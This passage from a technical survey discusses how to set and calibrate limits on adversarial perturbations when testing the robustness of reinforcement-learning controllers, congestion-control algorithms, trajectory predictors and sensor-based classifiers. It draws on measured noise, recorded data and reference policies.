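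Using this ratio in a test can make the tester miss the more damaging of two pushes, even if both are within the limits. If a small push has a squared size of 1 and causes a cost of 5, while a large one has a squared size of 100 and causes a cost of 200, the ratio is higher for the small push. The ratio can even be highest for almost no push at all. A pendulum that starts slightly off balance incurs some cost without any push, so the ratio grows without bound as the disturbance approaches zero. Lee and Lee's algorithm adds 1 to each of the two quantities it divides by in its updates, which in effect keeps the ratio finite. The added 1 acts somewhat like a trade-off parameter, since its influence depends on the units of cost and force, although Lee and Lee describe the method as having no such parameter.

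The ratio also doesn't cap the force, so Lee and Lee set hard limits of ±2.5 for a single pendulum on a cart and ±5 for a double one. They compared CoDRA with RARL, an older method whose adversary has the same force limits but maximises only cost. When they replaced the adversary with a constant push of 4 on the double pendulum, CoDRA's policies had an average cost of 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL's. The pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA and in at least 54% with every other method in the main comparison. On the single pendulum, RARL had the lower average cost, but the difference was not statistically clear.

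These results suggest that training against a restrained adversary can work better when falls are hard to recover from. The ratio may not explain the whole difference, because RARL trained its controller and adversary in alternating blocks while CoDRA updated both at every step. The results also don't show that the ratio helps an adversary find worst cases, because the evaluation used fixed pushes and changes in mass instead of a trained adversary.

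### When the adversary makes the task impossible

An adversary can obey every limit and still cause a failure that reveals nothing about the system. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. A robot on open ground can recover even if an adversary corrupts nearly all of its readings, but the same corruption makes crossing the bridge virtually impossible, however well the robot has been trained. A robust policy should take another route if there is one. If the bridge is the only way across, every policy fails, so the results don't show which policies are better.

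Tightening the limit until the bridge can be crossed would make the adversary harmless everywhere else. The tester therefore needs more than a limit on perturbation size to exclude unavoidable failures.

### CCLab's delay requirement

A related problem arose in CCLab when its adversary distorted the minimum round-trip time. Chen and colleagues first rewarded the adversary with the negative of the reward used to train Orca and Canopy. That reward is the controller's throughput minus a penalty for lost packets, scaled down when the round-trip time rises too far above its minimum. The adversary could therefore earn reward by reducing throughput or increasing delay.

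Perturbations of up to 50% mainly increased queuing delay for Orca and Canopy. For BBR and Vegas, they greatly reduced utilisation but also reduced queuing delay. A controller that sends less has shorter queues, so Chen and colleagues could not tell whether BBR and Vegas had been harmed or had just moved to a more cautious setting. They also had no fair way to compare BBR and Vegas with Orca and Canopy.

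In the redesigned reward, the adversary's target is utilisation alone, and queuing delay becomes a condition. If $U_t$ is utilisation and $c$ is a fixed penalty, the adversary receives

$$-U_t - c \quad \text{if queuing delay is below the threshold } \tau, \qquad -U_t \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

For this test, $\tau$ is the controller's average queuing delay without an adversary. Delay counts as below the threshold only if both the latest measurement and a short moving average are below it. Chen and colleagues suggest averaging over five steps.

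The condition makes a drop in utilisation much easier to interpret, because the controller is no longer getting shorter queues in return. But only a penalty enforces the condition, so the adversary can still violate it. With perturbations of 50%, Orca's average queuing delay was 4.23 milliseconds, slightly below its normal 4.31, and Vegas's also fell. Because the penalty uses a moving average, an adversary could also avoid it by producing one step with a delay of five times $\tau$, followed by four steps with an empty queue.

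The condition compares a controller with its own normal behaviour, not with the best any controller could have achieved. It therefore did not exclude the bandwidth trace that kept jumping between 1 and 96 Mbps, which also raised Orca's queuing delay.

### Scoring against a reference

A more direct approach is to score the system against a reference. In *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to find conditions in which a network protocol does badly although good performance is feasible, with a model of optimal performance as the reference. AdvNet builds on that work and lets the tester choose the reference.

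The simplest reference is the link's capacity, but no controller can fully match it because a controller needs time to discover the extra capacity when bandwidth suddenly rises. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also use other controllers as references, since whatever a real controller achieves is feasible. To find regressions, they compare a new version of a controller with the old one. They also compare multipath TCP, which lets one connection use two network paths, with the same software restricted to one path. An extra path should never make a connection slower, so any case where multipath TCP performs worse is a fault.

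When delay matters too, AdvNet first combines it with throughput:

$$w \cdot \frac{\text{throughput}}{\text{maximum throughput}} + (1 - w) \cdot \frac{\text{minimum delay}}{\text{delay}}.$$

With $w = 1$ only throughput counts, and with $w = 0.5$ throughput and queue length count equally. A controller that gives up throughput for shorter queues gets credit for them, so this weighting deals with the trade-off that spoiled CCLab's first reward.

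### How AdvNet searches

AdvNet describes a network as a series of intervals, each with its own bandwidth, latency (the time a packet takes to cross the link) and duration. The queue length is constant within a run. In the main experiments the ranges were:

| Parameter | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 1 Mbps | 100 Mbps |
| Latency | 5 ms | 100 ms |
| Duration of an interval | 0.5 s | 2.5 s |
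| Queue length | 500 | 10,000 |

There is no explicit limit on change, so bandwidth can go from 1 to 100 Mbps between one interval and the next. But each interval lasts at least half a second, so conditions can change at most twice a second. This implicit limit restricts how often jumps occur, not how large they are, so its effect is closer to that of a variability limit than a smoothness limit. Even if latency is 100 milliseconds in each direction, the controller has time for two full round trips before the next change.

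Ahmed and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to generate each trace before the run. It swaps segments between two promising traces and replaces some values at random. They decided against an adversary that reacts during the run because it would have to stay synchronised with both the system and the reference, and small timing differences often left it acting on outdated information. In one-hour searches, the genetic algorithm scored 23% higher on average than random generation, and two other optimisers did about as well as the genetic algorithm.

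This kind of search works easily with AdvNet's limits because each value has its own fixed range. With a smoothness limit, swapping segments could produce a trace that violates the limit even if both parent traces satisfied it. For example, a segment ending at 90 Mbps might be followed by one starting at 10 Mbps. The tester could repair such a trace by running it through the interval algorithm from left to right.

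Much of the remaining effort goes into handling noise. AdvNet runs each trace several times, usually five, and uses the median result for the system and for the reference. It reserves the last 10% of its time for choosing among the 25 best traces. In this phase, it runs each trace again, drops the half with the lowest average scores, and repeats this until at most five are left. Those five share the remaining time. Using more than 10% of the time for this selection lowered the final scores because it left less time for the search.

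The choice of description had a larger effect than any of these refinements. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the intervals with packet-delivery moments, the description that CC-Fuzz uses, and kept the search settings the same, the best scores relative to link capacity were much lower:

| Controller | Best score with delivery moments | Best score with AdvNet's intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Vegas | 27% | 85% |
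| BBR | 14% | 79% |
| Cubic | 30% | 46% |
| Reno | 29% | 41% |

One reason for the gap is that the search has more values to choose, which is also why adding delivery moments lowered BBR's score. The size of the search space cannot explain the whole gap, because AdvNet's intervals also let the adversary change latency directly, which delivery moments do not. The results compare only the two descriptions, not the complete tools, since CC-Fuzz uses a different genetic algorithm and can also generate competing traffic.

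### What AdvNet found

Some of AdvNet's traces exposed faults in the Linux kernel. In one trace, the adversary kept the round-trip time high for about a second and then cut it sharply, so packets sent after the cut overtook earlier ones. The receiver reported a gap, and the BBR sender retransmitted a packet that was only late. After both copies arrived, the receiver failed to update its record of which packet it needed next. It kept requesting a packet it already had until BBR stopped sending and waited for a timeout. AdvNet did not find this fault in a newer kernel from BBR's developers.

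A smoothness limit on latency could have hidden the fault. A packet sent at time $s$ with latency $\ell(s)$ arrives at $s + \ell(s)$, so a later packet can overtake it only if latency falls by more than the time between sending the two. If latency could fall by no more than 1 millisecond per millisecond, no packet would overtake another. This is one reason Ahmed and colleagues see value in testing conditions that may not occur in today's networks.

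In a second case, BBR and Cubic shared a link. A connection behaved normally for 40 to 80 seconds, then began sending one packet at a time and did not recover in the remaining 25 to 60 seconds. BBR's developers acknowledged the problem.

AdvNet also found conditions in which version 1 of BBR achieved more than five times the throughput of version 3. All four multipath controllers in the kernel sometimes did worse with two paths than with one. In one trace, the controller Balia had 85.5% lower throughput with the second path because a late acknowledgement made it slow down on both paths.

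Ahmed and colleagues then tested each of 17 kernel controllers with each of the other 16 as the reference, once with throughput alone and once with throughput and delay weighted equally. AdvNet searched each of the 544 scenarios for two hours and found adversarial conditions in 448 of them (82%). Not all 448 are necessarily flaws, because controllers make different compromises, and each of two sound designs can beat the other under conditions that suit it. Very large gaps are stronger evidence of a flaw. With throughput alone, BBR scored above 0.8 against every reference, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to the kernel fault.

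TCP LP was among the hardest controllers to harm in AdvNet's throughput tests, but it lost the most utilisation of the six controllers in CCLab's bandwidth test. AdvNet compares a controller with other controllers on the same trace, while CCLab compares it with its own results on random traces. The two tools also allow different network conditions. A robustness ranking can therefore depend heavily on the limits placed on the adversary and on how harm is scored.

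### Choosing the best of several references

The choice of reference also determines which weaknesses a test can find. With throughput and delay weighted equally, only 6 of the 16 references revealed a large gap for BBR. If the reference has the same weakness as the system under test, both do badly and the score stays low.

Hè and colleagues reduce this risk by running several references on every trace and using the best. Their tool, ReGuard, maximises

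$$\text{best reference's reward} - \text{system's reward}.$$

ReGuard was used to compare Sage, a learned congestion controller, with BBR, Cubic and NewReno. It runs each controller in its own emulator and applies the same link changes to all of them at the same time. It discards steps where the runs fall out of sync, which deals with the difficulty that led Ahmed and colleagues to avoid reactive adversaries. Sage's average gap was 63.8% on ReGuard's traces and 1.7% on ordinary ones. In one example, occasional packet losses on a fast link left Sage with 94% less throughput than BBR.

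AdvNet and the 2019 method were both designed to look for failures where better performance is possible. Hè and colleagues inaccurately describe them as searching for low raw reward and so tending to find conditions in which no policy can succeed. ReGuard's advance is to use several references at once. Adding a reference can raise but never lower the best result on a trace, which gives a closer estimate of what was achievable.

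Hè and colleagues also prove that ReGuard's result falls short of the true worst case by at most the shortfall of the search plus the distance between the best reference and the best possible policy. Neither quantity is known in practice, so a tester can't use the proof to work out how close a particular result is to the worst case.

Calling the whole gap avoidable is also a slight overstatement, because ReGuard picks the best reference after the run, when the conditions are known. Suppose two traces begin identically, but fast sending then works better on one and cautious sending works better on the other. The best reference may differ between them, and a controller cannot determine from the shared beginning which one to follow.

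### Keeping part of the reward attainable

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues build solvability into the limit itself. At each point in a run, their reward-preserving attacks must leave a fraction $\alpha$ of the reward at stake within reach:

$$Q_{\text{attack}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{none}} - Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

Each $Q$ is the highest return that any policy could expect from that point on. $Q_{\text{none}}$ is that return without an attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the return under the worst attack within the ordinary limits, and $Q_{\text{attack}}$ is the return under the attack in question. If the best possible return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, an attack with $\alpha = 0.6$ must leave a return of at least 68 possible, though the policy being attacked may get much less.

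The adversary can therefore use strong perturbations on open ground but only weak ones on the bridge. In a small grid world, ordinary worst-case planning was so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. A version with $\alpha = 0.3$ reached the goal while still accounting for the uncertainty.

Nobody knows the best possible returns for complex tasks, so Schott and colleagues estimate them with a neural network. At each step they consider 40 perturbation sizes and find the largest one that the estimates allow. They then draw the size they use at random from a distribution based on that largest size, so that the network also learns about other sizes. They use a slowly updated copy of the policy they are training in place of the best possible policy.

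Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, by perturbing its readings. Training with a constant perturbation size made policies robust mainly to that size. Training with random sizes protected against a wider range, and training with reward-preserving attacks at $\alpha = 0.6$ did better still, with higher returns with and without perturbations. The evidence is limited to three training runs per setting on one robot, and they have not yet tested attacks that change the environment.

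Using the method to test a finished system would require a different reference policy. In one experiment, Schott and colleagues kept the robot's policy fixed and also used it as the reference. Lower values of $\alpha$ led to larger perturbations and lower returns, as they intended. But the adversary chose perturbations that left the policy a set share of its own return, so $\alpha$ largely determined the damage that a test is supposed to measure. A tester would need a separate policy, trained to cope with the same attacks, to estimate how much reward was still attainable.

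## Setting the limits from measurement noise and recorded data

Enforcing a limit exactly does not make its value realistic. CCLab's 5% limit on errors in the minimum round-trip time may or may not match ordinary noise, because its developers never measured that noise. Testers who want their limits to represent ordinary conditions can derive them from data:

1. Obtain the instrument's errors, from its specification or by measuring them.
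2. Estimate how widely the errors spread, how much they change from one reading to the next, and how far they drift over longer periods.
3. Set each limit at a stated quantile, such as the size that 99.7% of errors stay below.
4. Check whether sequences that satisfy all the limits together still resemble the recorded errors.

To measure errors, the tester must know the true value. This is easy for a motion sensor lying still on a bench. In other cases the tester may need a more accurate instrument alongside the one being tested, since ordinary readings mix errors with real changes. An environment perturbation such as bandwidth has no error to separate out, so the tester can apply the same steps to recorded values of the quantity itself.

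### Spread, change and drift

If errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and each has a correlation of $\rho$ with the next, the change between neighbouring errors has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

This is $1.41\sigma$ for independent errors and $0.45\sigma$ for errors with a correlation of 0.9. A tester who assumes independence when the correlation is 0.9 would therefore set the smoothness limit about three times too loose.

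Engineers often measure slow drift with the *Allan variance*. They divide a long recording into consecutive blocks of length $\tau$, average each block, and compare neighbouring averages $\bar y_j$ and $\bar y_{j+1}$:

$$\sigma_A^2(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean of } (\bar y_{j+1} - \bar y_j)^2.$$

The square root is the Allan deviation. Quadrupling the block length halves the deviation if the noise is independent, but drift does not average out, so the deviation eventually levels off and then rises as the blocks get longer. The deviation was lowest at 579 seconds for the accelerometer in *Towards Navigation-Grade and Deployable Optomechanical Accelerometry* (2025) and at about 250 seconds for the gyroscope in *Towards Learning-Based Gyrocompassing* (2023). Averaging beyond that point does not reduce the error further, so an adversary that represents such a sensor should be able to sustain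 a small error for many minutes.

At the left end of the curve, where each block contains one reading, the Allan deviation is the typical step-to-step change divided by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives the smoothness limit directly.

Limits calibrated on simulated noise can be too loose in some respects and too strict in others. *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism* (2026) compares more than nine hours of data from a real motion sensor with the noise model in Stonefish, a simulator for underwater robots. The simulated noise was almost entirely independent from reading to reading and lacked realistic drift, so limits based on it would allow too much rapid change and too little slow change.

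### Realistic limits that allow an unrealistic sequence

Suppose a sensor's errors have a mean of zero, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a lag-one correlation of 0.9, and each error is 0.9 times the previous one plus a new random term. This is a sampled version of the first-order Gauss-Markov model, which *The Setting of IMU Parameters in Kalman Filtering-based Information Fusion* (2026) fits to motion sensors using an Allan variance plot.

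The step-to-step changes have a standard deviation of 0.045. Setting both limits at three standard deviations gives a magnitude limit of 0.3 and a smoothness limit of 0.134, and 99.7% of errors and changes fall within them.

An adversary can now hold the error at 0.3 for 100 steps. No value exceeds the magnitude limit, and nothing changes after the first step. But the mean of $n$ such errors has variance

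$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho^k\right].$$

For $n = 100$ the bracket is 17.2, so the mean has a standard deviation of 0.041. A mean of 0.3 is about seven standard deviations from zero, which this noise would essentially never produce. The mismatch grows with the length of the run:

| Steps averaged | Standard deviation of the mean | Three-sigma limit on the mean | A constant 0.3, in standard deviations |
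|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.256 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.124 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.041 | 21.9 |

Adding the limits in the third column excludes the constant offset. The tester needs limits over several window lengths, because a limit over only the longest window would still let error build up partway through it.

The same two limits allow an error that alternates between $+0.067$ and $-0.067$. This error changes by 0.134 at every step, whereas the noise changes by 0.036 on average. A variability limit of about 0.044, which is three standard deviations above the noise's average change over 100 steps, excludes it.

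A single limit on the Mahalanobis distance of the whole sequence can't replace all these limits, even though it accounts for every correlation. For 100 steps of this noise, the squared distance averages 100 and stays below 149 in 99.9% of cases. A limit of 149 easily excludes the alternating sequence, which has a squared distance of about 850, but it allows the constant offset, which has a squared distance of only 56, less than typical noise. The offset's distance is low because its deviation is concentrated in the mean, and it has almost none of the small random changes that contribute most of the distance in real noise. A tester who cares about sustained errors therefore has to limit the mean directly.

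A limit on the mean also has to allow for bias. *Customizable Stochastic High Fidelity Model of the Sensors and Camera* (2021) models a sensor's error as the sum of a fixed offset, a random walk and independent noise. If the sensor in the example could have a fixed offset of 0.3, the adversary's constant sequence would be realistic. The tester cannot find this offset from the Allan variance, because subtracting neighbouring averages cancels any constant, as *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* (2017) points out. The offset has to come from the sensor's specification or from comparing the sensor with a known value.

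The quantile also needs a stated time span. In a run of 1,000 steps, the example noise exceeds its three-sigma magnitude limit 2.7 times on average, so many ordinary runs exceed a limit that 99.7% of individual readings satisfy. To set a limit for whole runs, the tester can simulate or record many runs and find the limit that 99% of them stay within. If three limits each admit 99% of runs, together they may admit only 97%, so the tester should count the runs that satisfy all three.

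### Lane widths and recorded driving

For a moving vehicle, limits can come from the road, the vehicle's mechanics or recorded driving. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) used all three to test Trajectron++, a model that predicts where nearby road users will go. Their adversary altered the path of a car turning left in front of a self-driving car, using 1,024 turns that 16 people made in a driving simulator.

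A lane is 3.5 metres wide and a car 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane can shift by 0.9 metres to either side without leaving it. This gave a magnitude limit of 0.9 metres, which is large for positions only a tenth of a second apart. Moving a single position by 5 centimetres changes the implied acceleration by 10 metres per second squared, about as much as very hard braking, and moving it by 0.9 metres changes the acceleration by 180 metres per second squared.

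An earlier method therefore also bounded speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes, using the spread of those quantities in the data. Schumann and colleagues compared it with their own approach, in which the adversary changes the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path. It can change acceleration by at most 2 metres per second squared and curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. The resulting acceleration must also stay within the extremes in the data. When the adversary tried to maximise the average prediction error, the results were:

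| What the adversary changed | Limits | Prediction error (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Positions | 0.9 m | 4.05 | 53.4 |
| Positions | 0.9 m, plus speed, acceleration and jerk from the data | 3.07 | 49.4 |
| Acceleration and curvature | 0.9 m, plus control limits | 1.03 | 1.7 |
| Acceleration and curvature | the same, with the car's later path limited too | 0.25 | 0.9 |

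Limits taken from recorded driving barely helped. The average acceleration was still five times that of gravity, and the paths included turns with a radius under 5 centimetres. Schumann and colleagues mainly blame the lack of a limit on how far the controls could depart from the original ones. They add that the recordings included several collisions, whose extreme accelerations and curvatures widened the bounds for every other path. They suggest setting the limit at a quantile instead of the extremes, and loosening the limit only for recorded paths that already exceed it.

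The last row of the table adds a requirement that the car's later path stay close to the recorded one. Without it, the adversary could alter the car's past so much that the car could no longer make the turn it made in the recording. The model's prediction would then count as wrong for failing to match a turn that was no longer possible. Adding the requirement cut the measured error by three quarters.

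In another of their attacks, the car collided with the self-driving car while the model predicted a safe path. The attack succeeded in 72% of cases, moving the car's past positions by 7 centimetres or less on average. This result is harder to interpret as a weakness of the model, because the adversary also controlled what the car did after the prediction. Some of the collisions may come from late swerves that no model could have foreseen.

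### Noise that two detectors share

Setting a separate limit for each sensor ignores any connection between sensors. The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, uses bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber. To align a crystal, operators rotate it while one detector near the crystal and another at the absorber record particle losses. At the right angle, losses typically dip near the crystal and peak at the absorber. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network designed to detect this pattern.

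The signals have two main kinds of noise. Electronics disturb each detector independently, while fluctuations in the beam affect both. The perturbation of detector $c$ at time $t$ is therefore

$$\delta_{t,c} = s_c\,(0.10\,u_t + 0.02\,w_{t,c}), \qquad |u_t| \le 1,\quad |w_{t,c}| \le 1,$$

where $s_c$ is the standard deviation of that detector's signal in the window, $u_t$ is shared and $w_{t,c}$ is separate for each detector. In units of $s_c$, either signal can move by up to 0.12, but the two movements can differ by at most 0.04. An ordinary magnitude limit of 0.12 would let one signal rise by 0.12 while the other fell by 0.12, which would imitate or hide the very pattern the network looks for.

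Fink and colleagues chose limits of 0.10 and 0.02 after analysing noise in normal recordings, and they describe them as a conservative upper bound. One weakness is that the limits scale with the window's standard deviation. A tall peak raises the standard deviation, so the adversary may add more noise to a window that contains one, although noise from the electronics need not grow with the signal.

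Standard attack tools do not handle such limits. A tool that attacks the network's input directly can also create inputs that no detector reading could produce, because it acts after preprocessing. The preprocessing software rescales each signal to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then pads short windows with zeros to 630 steps. The tool can alter that padding or shift the signal's mean away from 0.

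Fink and colleagues solve both problems by *reparameterising* the attack. The tool varies only $u$ and $w$, each between $-1$ and $1$. An extra layer in front of the network converts them into perturbed signals, rescales the signals and adds the zeros. All values of $u$ and $w$ in this range are therefore admissible, and the tool can still use gradients to find the most harmful ones.

When a tool called Foolbox attacked the input directly, the network appeared to withstand the attack in only 9.5% of test windows. The figure rose to 76.7% after the researchers converted the results back into detector signals and discarded the invalid ones. With the extra layer, it was 79.4% both before and after this check.

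The corrected figures still don't give the true worst case. On the same problem, Foolbox gave 79.4% and a second tool, ART, gave 83.8%, so ART must have missed successful attacks on at least a dozen of the 296 windows. A version of the direct attack that left the added zeros alone and rescaled its results lowered the figure to 66.9%, even after checking. Fink and colleagues say the check covered the added zeros and the bounds for each detector, but they don't mention the link between detectors. If the check ignored that link, the lower figure reflects a looser limit; otherwise, the reparameterised search missed many valid attacks.

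Halving both noise limits raised the share of windows that withstood the attack from 79.4% to 87.2%, while doubling them lowered it to 39.2%. Underestimating the noise by a factor of two would therefore hide a serious weakness.

### One perturbation for each reading

The CERN network classifies a sliding window, so each reading appears in many windows. Fink and colleagues showed that a single perturbation of one recording changed the network's classification across a series of neighbouring windows. They also define a smooth attack, which bounds how much the network's output changes between windows, not how quickly the perturbation changes.

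Su and colleagues require the adversary to use a single perturbation for each time stamp in a forecasting model's data, and they measured the effect of this rule. They attacked TimesNet, a forecasting model, on road-traffic data, letting the adversary change each value by up to 10%. A standard attack raised the squared forecasting error by 86% when it could perturb the same reading differently in every window, but by only 3.8% when each reading had to keep one perturbation.

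Much of that drop came from a poor search. To make the standard attack consistent, Su and colleagues had randomly picked one of its conflicting perturbations for each reading. Their own method sums the gradients from every window that contains a reading, then chooses a perturbation that harms those windows together. It raised the error by 15.5% under the same rule. The most damaging consistent perturbation must raise the error by at least that much, so a tester who only repaired the old attack would have underestimated the damage by a factor of four.

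### Detectability as a limit

A tester can require that a statistical test fail to distinguish the perturbed data from the original, rather than write down every property of realistic data. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) tried this in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* with learned controllers for a building's battery. The controllers use readings of 31 quantities, including temperature, sunlight and electricity prices, to control when the battery charges or discharges. The adversary falsifies the readings so that the battery charges when it should discharge, or the reverse.

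The researchers used the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares two sets of observations through a similarity function $k$:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}.$$

The bars denote averages over pairs. The first two terms measure similarity within each set and the last measures similarity between them, so the result is near zero when both sets come from the same distribution.

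They lowered the magnitude limit to 0.03, with most readings scaled from 0 to 1. The adversary could not change the time or the solar generation, and it could change net electricity consumption by only 0.00048, because the scaling of that reading made larger changes conspicuous. All readings also had to stay between 0 and 1, since a negative amount of sunlight would reveal the attack. Under these limits, the MMD test detected no difference between the original and perturbed readings, yet one controller's electricity consumption rose by nearly 10%. For a controller restricted to 20 charging levels, the strongest attack that passed the test raised consumption by only 3%.

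When Broda-Milian and colleagues applied the same test to the changes between consecutive readings, it clearly detected the attack, even though 97.6% of those changes were within the range found in the original data. The attack was detectable because of how often larger changes occurred, so a smoothness limit set at the largest recorded change would hardly have restricted the adversary. Calling an attack "undetectable" therefore means little unless the tester names the test and the statistic.

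When the researchers compared unperturbed readings with each other, different months failed the test because of the seasons, and odd and even hours also failed. They had to split each day's hours at random into two groups of 12 to get two halves that matched. They regard their comparison as favourable to the detector because it has the original readings, which a real operator would lack. But each perturbed reading is also a near copy of an original one, whereas two random halves of a year differ by chance. This makes small MMD values easier for the attack to achieve, and may be why it scored lower than any pair of normal halves.

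Using detectability to limit the adversary suits a robustness test in which the adversary represents an attacker who must avoid a known monitoring system. If the adversary represents sensor noise, a failed detection is weaker evidence that the noise is plausible, because a short run may provide too little data for the detection test to detect an implausible sequence.

### Comparing breaking noise with a specification

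A tester can also work in the opposite direction, first calculating how much error a system tolerates and then checking whether its sensors are accurate enough. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) computes the smallest error in sensor readings that can lead a neural controller into an unsafe state.

The method builds a tree of possible futures. At each state, a verification program finds the smallest error that would make the network choose each of its other actions. A branch's noise level is the largest error anywhere along it. The search always extends the branch with the lowest noise level and stops when a branch becomes unsafe. By then it has explored every branch with a lower level, so no smaller error could have caused the failure.

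For a neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, the smallest breaking error was about 0.6% of each input's range. This amounts to 385 feet in the distance to the other aircraft and 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees, in each of two angles. If $b_i$ is the breaking error for input $i$ and $s_i$ is the largest error that the sensor's specification permits, the safety margin is

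$$\min_i \frac{b_i}{s_i}.$$

Suppose the specification guarantees the distance to within 100 feet and the angles to within 1 degree. The ratios are 3.8 and 2.3, so the margin is 2.3. All the permitted errors could grow by that factor before leaving the region the calculation covers.

Many specifications give a standard deviation instead of a maximum. If 100 feet is the standard deviation and the errors are Gaussian, about one reading in 8,500 will be off by more than 385 feet. One such reading would not necessarily lead to a collision, because most of the unsafe aircraft paths needed errors at more than three quarters of their steps, and no failure in any of the systems came from an error at a single step. The calculation has no smoothness limit, so errors that must change gradually may need to be larger to cause a failure.

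The system tolerates more error in some inputs than in others. When only one input could be wrong, an error of 5 degrees in the bearing to the other aircraft was enough to cause a collision, compared with 8 degrees in its heading and more than a tenth of the range, or over 6,000 feet, in its distance. An engineer with these results would improve the bearing sensor first.

An ordinary attack can make the tolerable error look much larger than it is. On the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, Krish and colleagues proved that an error of 1.6% could cause a failure. The best of three existing attacks first succeeded at 1.65%, but the others needed 13.2% and 14.7%. A tester using either of those two would have overestimated the tolerable error by a factor of eight or nine.

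The guarantee holds only for a controller with a fixed list of actions, a given starting state (or a given collision, if the search runs backwards) and, for forward searches, a maximum number of steps (15 for Cart Pole). The researchers had to sample situations to cover many of them. An optimiser searching for the most vulnerable aircraft collision found one with a margin of 0.65%, although a grid of samples contained one at 0.63%. The margin is proven only for the situations examined, and a situation between the samples could have a smaller one.

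### Events missing from the records

All these methods depend on what the records contain. If 100 recorded runs include no sensor failure, failures could still occur in up to 3% of runs, at 95% confidence. A tester needs well over 1,000 runs to estimate a limit that 99.9% of runs satisfy from data alone.

Long recordings can contain little information about slow drift. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, 100 readings determine the mean only as well as six independent ones would. Nine hours of data from a motion sensor give only eight comparisons between consecutive hourly averages. The right end of an Allan variance plot, which is used to set how much slow drift to allow, is therefore its least certain part.

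Records can also come from the wrong conditions. Engineers usually measure Allan variance with the sensor at rest, whereas a sensor on a working robot vibrates and changes temperature. For the battery controllers, one month of weather data would give poor limits for the rest of the year, and new electric cars could change a household's consumption permanently.

Loosening every limit to include rare events creates the opposite problem, as the recorded collisions did in the driving data. It is better to keep separate *regimes*, each with its own limits and a statement of the conditions it represents. One regime could use quantiles from normal operation, while another starts from a recorded collision or sensor failure and varies it within limits suited to that event. For events nobody has recorded, the tester has to rely on physical limits, such as how hard a car can brake, and should state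 that these are not based on observed frequency.

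## Measuring the range between random noise and the worst case

A tester can make a test more severe by loosening the limits, which enlarges the admissible set, or by making the adversary search the same set harder. Both raise the reported damage, so the damage alone doesn't show which change the tester made.

Suppose a system adds up 100 perturbations, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and the damage is the total's final distance from zero. A random run ends about 8 away on average. The worst of 1,000 random runs typically ends about 34 away, and the worst of a million about 48. An optimiser that gives every perturbation the same sign reaches 100. The limit on perturbation size is 1 in all four cases, and only the search differs. Doubling the size of every perturbation doubles all four figures. Damage of 48 could therefore be the worst of a million random runs with a limit of 1, or the result of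 one average random run with a limit of 6.

Random search also makes slow progress against real systems. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) tested up to 700,000 random perturbations per image on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They caused far fewer errors than standard attacks of the same size, and the two became comparable only when the perturbations were large.

### Why random noise seldom finds the worst direction

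Consider a classifier with a flat boundary between two classes, and an input at distance $a$ from that boundary. An adversary moves straight towards the boundary and needs a perturbation of length $a$. A random perturbation of length $L$ spreads its length over all $d$ input dimensions, so it typically moves only $L/\sqrt{d}$ towards or away from the boundary. To cover the distance it needs

$$L \approx a\sqrt{d}.$$

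An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers, which makes $\sqrt{d}$ about 388.

The exact ratio depends on how often the noise is allowed to cross the boundary. With $d = 2{,}500$, noise of length $50a$ crosses it in 16% of draws. If the tester tolerates errors in only 1% of draws, the noise can be at most about $21a$ long. A worked example in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a ratio of at least 15 for the same number of dimensions.

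Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to curved boundaries. They measured curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary at every point, on either side. For purely random noise, their proof requires the ball's radius to be at least $5d$ times the distance $a$, or about 750,000 times for the image above, so the boundary has to be almost flat.

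They also studied an adversary that may search only within $m$ randomly chosen directions. The ratio is then $\sqrt{d/m}$. With 1% of the directions, the adversary needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the worst-case one, so noise can be mostly random and still be dangerous. On four networks, the average measured ratio was within 10% of this formula for every value of $m$ from $d$ down to $d/100$. The measurements did not come close to testing a single random direction, so they support the factor of 10 better than the factor of 388.

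The $\sqrt{d}$ result assumes a Euclidean limit. If each input may instead move by up to $\varepsilon$, a linear system with weights $w_i$ has a ratio of

$$\frac{\sum_i |w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

between the worst case and the typical effect of random shifts of $\pm\varepsilon$. This equals $\sqrt{d}$ when all the weights have the same size and 1 when only one input matters. A controller that relies on a single reading can therefore meet its worst case by chance.

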